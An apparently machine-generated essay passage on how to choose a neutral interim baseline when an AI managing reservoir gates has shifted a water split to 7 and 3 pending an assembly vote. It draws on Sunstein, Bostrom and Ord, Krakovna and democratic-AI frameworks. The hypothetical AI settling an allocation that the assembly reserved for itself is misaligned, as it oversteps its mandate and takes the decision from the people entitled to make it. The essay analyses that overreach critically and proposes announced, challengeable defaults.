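Lawyers have argued about this kind of neutrality for decades. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and for most of the next three decades it was hostile to minimum-wage and maximum-hours laws. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the Court's main error was its choice of baseline. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarises his argument as being that the justices treated a market shaped by judge-made law as natural and measured government action against it. A minimum wage then looked like taking money from employers to give to workers, and leaving wages alone looked like doing nothing, even though wages depended on property and contract rules that courts had made and enforced.

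Sunstein developed the point in *The Partial Constitution* (1993), where he calls the mistake "status quo neutrality". A court makes this mistake when it takes what people now own and earn as the starting point, then treats a government as neutral if the government leaves that distribution alone and partisan if it changes it.

Bernstein disputes this historical account. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) welcomed the criticism as a valuable but incomplete addition and conceded that the 1987 article was not a work of legal history. The concession weakens the argument little here, because someone can still mistake an arrangement that people made for a natural one, whatever the justices believed.

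The mistake of treating a chosen arrangement as natural is easier to spot at a reservoir than in a labour market. The AI chose the 7 to 3 split of the water in week 8, and it renews that choice every week it holds the gates there. The 5 and 5 split isn't natural either, since somebody chose it before the AI arrived. Even if the baseline were the river as it ran before the dam, the law would still have to settle who may draw from it.

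All this shows that keeping an arrangement needs a reason, but it doesn't rule one out. A's farmers may well have one if they have already planted for 7 units a week. It also doesn't supply a better baseline. Equal shares can be unfair, because if A has twice as many people as B, a split of 5 and 5 gives each person in A half as much water as each person in B.

### Would a change the other way be worse too?

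People sometimes favor a baseline only because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test*, by the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), offers a way to detect this status quo bias, in which someone wrongly judges an option to be better because it is the status quo. One study it cites asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% chose the better service at its higher price.

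Their test applies to anything that can go up or down. It involves asking people who think raising it would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes is claiming that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that small moves in either direction make things worse. Few possible values are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were, and the person should explain why it is. If they don't, there is reason to suspect bias.

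Suppose the clerk thinks a split of 7 and 3 is better than either 6 and 4 or 8 and 2. The clerk then has to explain why the best split is exactly where the AI happened to stop. One possible explanation is that the AI stopped there because total harvest peaks at 7 and 3. But that makes the split best only for someone who cares about total harvest and not about who grows it. The test is then useful because it reveals the value judgment behind "keep the status quo."

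Bostrom and Ord accept several other explanations, including adaptation. Evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. A split that the districts had adjusted by trial and error for fifty years might deserve similar respect, but one that has stood only since week 8 doesn't. Even an old split deserves less respect in a drought, because the argument holds only if conditions have stayed much the same.

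Another explanation is the cost of switching, which may be why the United States has never fully adopted the metric system. Bostrom and Ord warn that people easily overstate such costs, since a society bears them once and keeps the benefits for good. The costs matter more for a waiting AI, because a temporary split lasts only until the vote. The assembly may then reverse it, so the farmers could go through two switches for eight weeks of benefit. That is a reasonable ground for leaving the gates alone, whether or not the 7 and 3 split is fair.

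They also argue that not knowing how a change will turn out is no reason to avoid it unless the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

The AI has one more answer, which lies outside their argument because they consider only consequences. It would refuse to move to either 6 and 4 or 8 and 2, since neither choice is the AI's to make. That answer passes the test, and it is the right thing for an AI to say about the assembly's question. But it explains only why the AI should stop choosing, not why it should stop at 7 and 3 rather than at the last split B accepted.

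Swapping the districts is a variation on the test (not one that Bostrom and Ord propose) that deals with that gap better. If the AI had moved two units from A to B instead, would the clerk still want the gates left where they were? A clerk who says yes is following a rule, such as "leave things as they stand when the instruction arrives", while one who hesitates was probably defending A's water.

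### Does a baseline have to be fair?

AI researchers have a reply to most of this. In 2020 a reader asked Victoria Krakovna whether a penalty for side effects should take account of how good the baseline is, since in some of her examples the baseline is what ought to happen, while in the red-light example it is a dead pedestrian. Krakovna answered that the baseline describes "what happens by default", not what should happen, and is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. A death that would happen even if nobody deployed the agent is not part of the agent's impact. Saying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular setting, which designers of these penalties try to do without.

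This seems right for a yardstick. An engineer can report that B has received 6 units less than it would have at 5 and 5 without claiming that B deserves those units. The engineer could also publish the shortfall against three different baselines and commit to none of them.

The reply mostly fails once the baseline governs what the AI does for months. The filter worked because the default was separate from the agent's conduct. At the reservoir, the 7 and 3 split "happens by default" only because the AI holds the gates in position. There is also no longer an excuse for leaving out human input, since the assembly exists to provide it. And the AI has to pick one gate setting rather than publish three side by side. Choosing 7 and 3 over 5 and 5 moves 16 units of water between week 12 and the vote.

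The choice may also affect the vote. In another study that Bostrom and Ord describe, an investment became much more popular when the researchers presented it as the one people already held. Assembly members from neither district could likewise lean towards a split that has been running for months. The clerk's wording of the question also matters. Credit card companies once lobbied to have the gap between card and cash prices called a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge", because people mind a loss more than a missed gain. A motion for equal shares takes two units from A if the gates stand at 7 and 3, while a motion for 7 and 3 takes two units from B if they stand at 5 and 5. We can only guess how strong either effect would be in a real assembly, but each would help whichever side the baseline already favoured.

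Part of Krakovna's reply still holds. A temporary arrangement can be the right one to keep for a few weeks without being just. If it had to be just, the AI would have to settle the assembly's question before it could wait for the assembly's answer. No baseline is neutral in its effects, but people can fairly ask that it be neutral in the sense that whoever chose it did so for reasons that don't depend on which district gains.

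### A decision for the group

If every candidate baseline favours somebody, choosing one is a smaller version of the decision the assembly has reserved for itself. Neither the AI nor the clerk has any special claim to make that choice.

Writers on collective control of AI support this in general terms. Bachmann and colleagues argue that how much weight each group of affected people gets at each stage of building an AI system should itself be decided democratically, for example by a deliberative council advised by experts. Otherwise, someone could use a technical argument to override what the public wanted. "The status quo is 7 and 3, because that is how the gates stand" is such an argument. They also count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who can't easily take part. People who will need the reservoir next year have no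 district council, so they would need such a representative to argue for the last row of the table.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) argues that the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when those people can't opt out, and when the stakes justify the cost. One of its examples is decisions by AI systems that play a large part in running utilities. The choice of the reservoir's baseline clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because the paper's model of a citizens' assembly has 100 people deliberating for 60 hours, which is a lot of effort for allocating 16 units of water.

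Their Democracy Levels framework grades how far an authority, such as an AI company or a regulator, has handed over its power to decide:

- At level 0, the authority decides alone.
- At level 1, a democratic process informs it.
- At level 2, the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand.
- At level 3, the decision is binding.
- At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met, such as a plan to release a new model.
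- At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues don't say what should apply while a democratic process is running. They come close when they name a "bias for inaction" among quarrelling stakeholders as a problem that such a process can cure, and when they count a need for emergency responses as a reason for handing over less power. Their long questionnaire for judging a democratic system covers topics such as representation, deliberation and public trust, but has no question about the interim. In their example, a hypothetical British assembly spends 60 hours on the risks of persuasion by AI, but they don't say which rules the persuading systems follow in the meantime. They could easily fix this omission by adding questions about what applies until the decision, who chose it, and when it ends.

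### What holds while the group chooses the baseline?

Suppose the clerk agrees in week 12 and asks the assembly to choose the baseline. The gates still need a setting until the assembly decides, so it would first have to choose an interim baseline. That choice would also take time, so the assembly would need another interim baseline before it, and so on.

In practice this regress stops at once, because the gates are always in some position. They stay at 7 and 3, where the AI left them, and A benefits while everybody else hesitates over how to choose fairly. So an assembly that refuses to choose a baseline until it has settled how to choose one has in effect accepted the baseline set by whoever acted last.

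The regress does much less harm if each wait is far shorter than the one before. Over the eight weeks to the vote, the choice between a 7–3 split and a 5–5 split makes a difference of 16 units to B. If a committee can pick the baseline within a week, only 2 units depend on the split used during that week. If the committee's chair can pick that temporary split within a day, less than 0.3 units depend on the split used that day, and B would probably rather lose the water than argue about it. Shorter waits don't solve the problem for a loss that comes all at once, such as the failure of the intake, so that kind of loss needs its own rule.

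### Ways to stop the regress

The cleanest way to choose a baseline is for the assembly to adopt a rule before any dispute. In week 0 neither district knew which way the AI would move water, so both could have judged the rule "go back to the last split that nobody contested" on its merits. At Level 4 of the framework, authorities already commit in advance to start a process when a condition is met. They could also specify in that commitment which setting applies until the process ends.

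Such a rule is fair only to the extent that the people choosing it don't know whom it will favor. If A has the better farmland and everyone knows that the AI's task is to raise the total harvest, A can guess that the AI will send it more water and will vote for "leave the gates as they stand". The rule may also fit a later dispute badly, which was Kavanaugh's objection to any fixed definition of the status quo. And if the waterworks' engineers write the rule by themselves, they make the same one-sided choice as the clerk, only earlier. A contract that fixes the null action in advance likewise settles which baseline applies without making it fair.

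A neutral third party can deal with cases that no rule covers. Ovadya and colleagues describe outside organisations that run deliberations for companies and governments, roughly as a vendor supplies an election system, and they think this separation can help to prevent fraud. An arbitrator for the reservoir would still have to choose a row of the table, but would have no fields in either district. Appointing one is difficult because, in week 12, A and B will each look for an arbitrator who leans their way. The gates stay at 7 and 3 until they agree, so A can hold out for a favourable one. The terms of reference matter too. In the British example, the organisers shape the agenda at the start, which limits how far the assembly's own members control it. If the clerk asks an arbitrator to choose between a 7–3 split and a 6–4 split, even a neutral arbitrator can't give B 5 units.

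The clerk could instead impose a default that soon expires. The framework allows for decisions that bind for only two years, or until a model passes a certain test, and a gate setting could likewise last for one week. But B gains by stalling the committee if the gates then go back to 5 and 5, and A gains if they go back to 7 and 3. Whatever applies after the expiry date is therefore the real baseline, and the official default only postpones it. People will also be tempted to let the default run on, as with courts' administrative stays. Expiry works better if it forces a meeting. The setting would stay in place for the moment, but the committee would have to meet within a day or two to confirm or replace it.

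Finally, the AI could apply a narrow default, announce it, and let people challenge it. The default would cover only what the AI can't avoid setting, here the split, and a separate rule would protect the intake. The announcement would give the setting, the reason for it, what each district gains or loses compared with the other candidate baselines, and where to send a challenge. B might still dislike the result, but it would know by Monday that the AI had picked a baseline. If the AI quietly left the gates alone, people might think there was nothing to pick.

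A right of challenge is of little use unless somebody can rule on the challenge quickly. A challenge also shouldn't move the gates by itself, or A and B would challenge in turn and the farmers' water supply would change every week. It could instead trigger a committee meeting, as a stated condition triggers a process at level 4. Even then, better-organised districts would have an advantage. A district with a full-time water manager will object the same afternoon, while one whose council meets every six weeks may lose up to six weeks of water before it objects.

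Nobody wrote a rule in advance, and by week 12 it is probably too late to agree on an arbitrator. The clerk can still have the AI announce a narrow default that day, tell both districts how to challenge it, and call a committee for the following week. The committee could then write a rule for future disputes, before either district knows which of them will be complaining.
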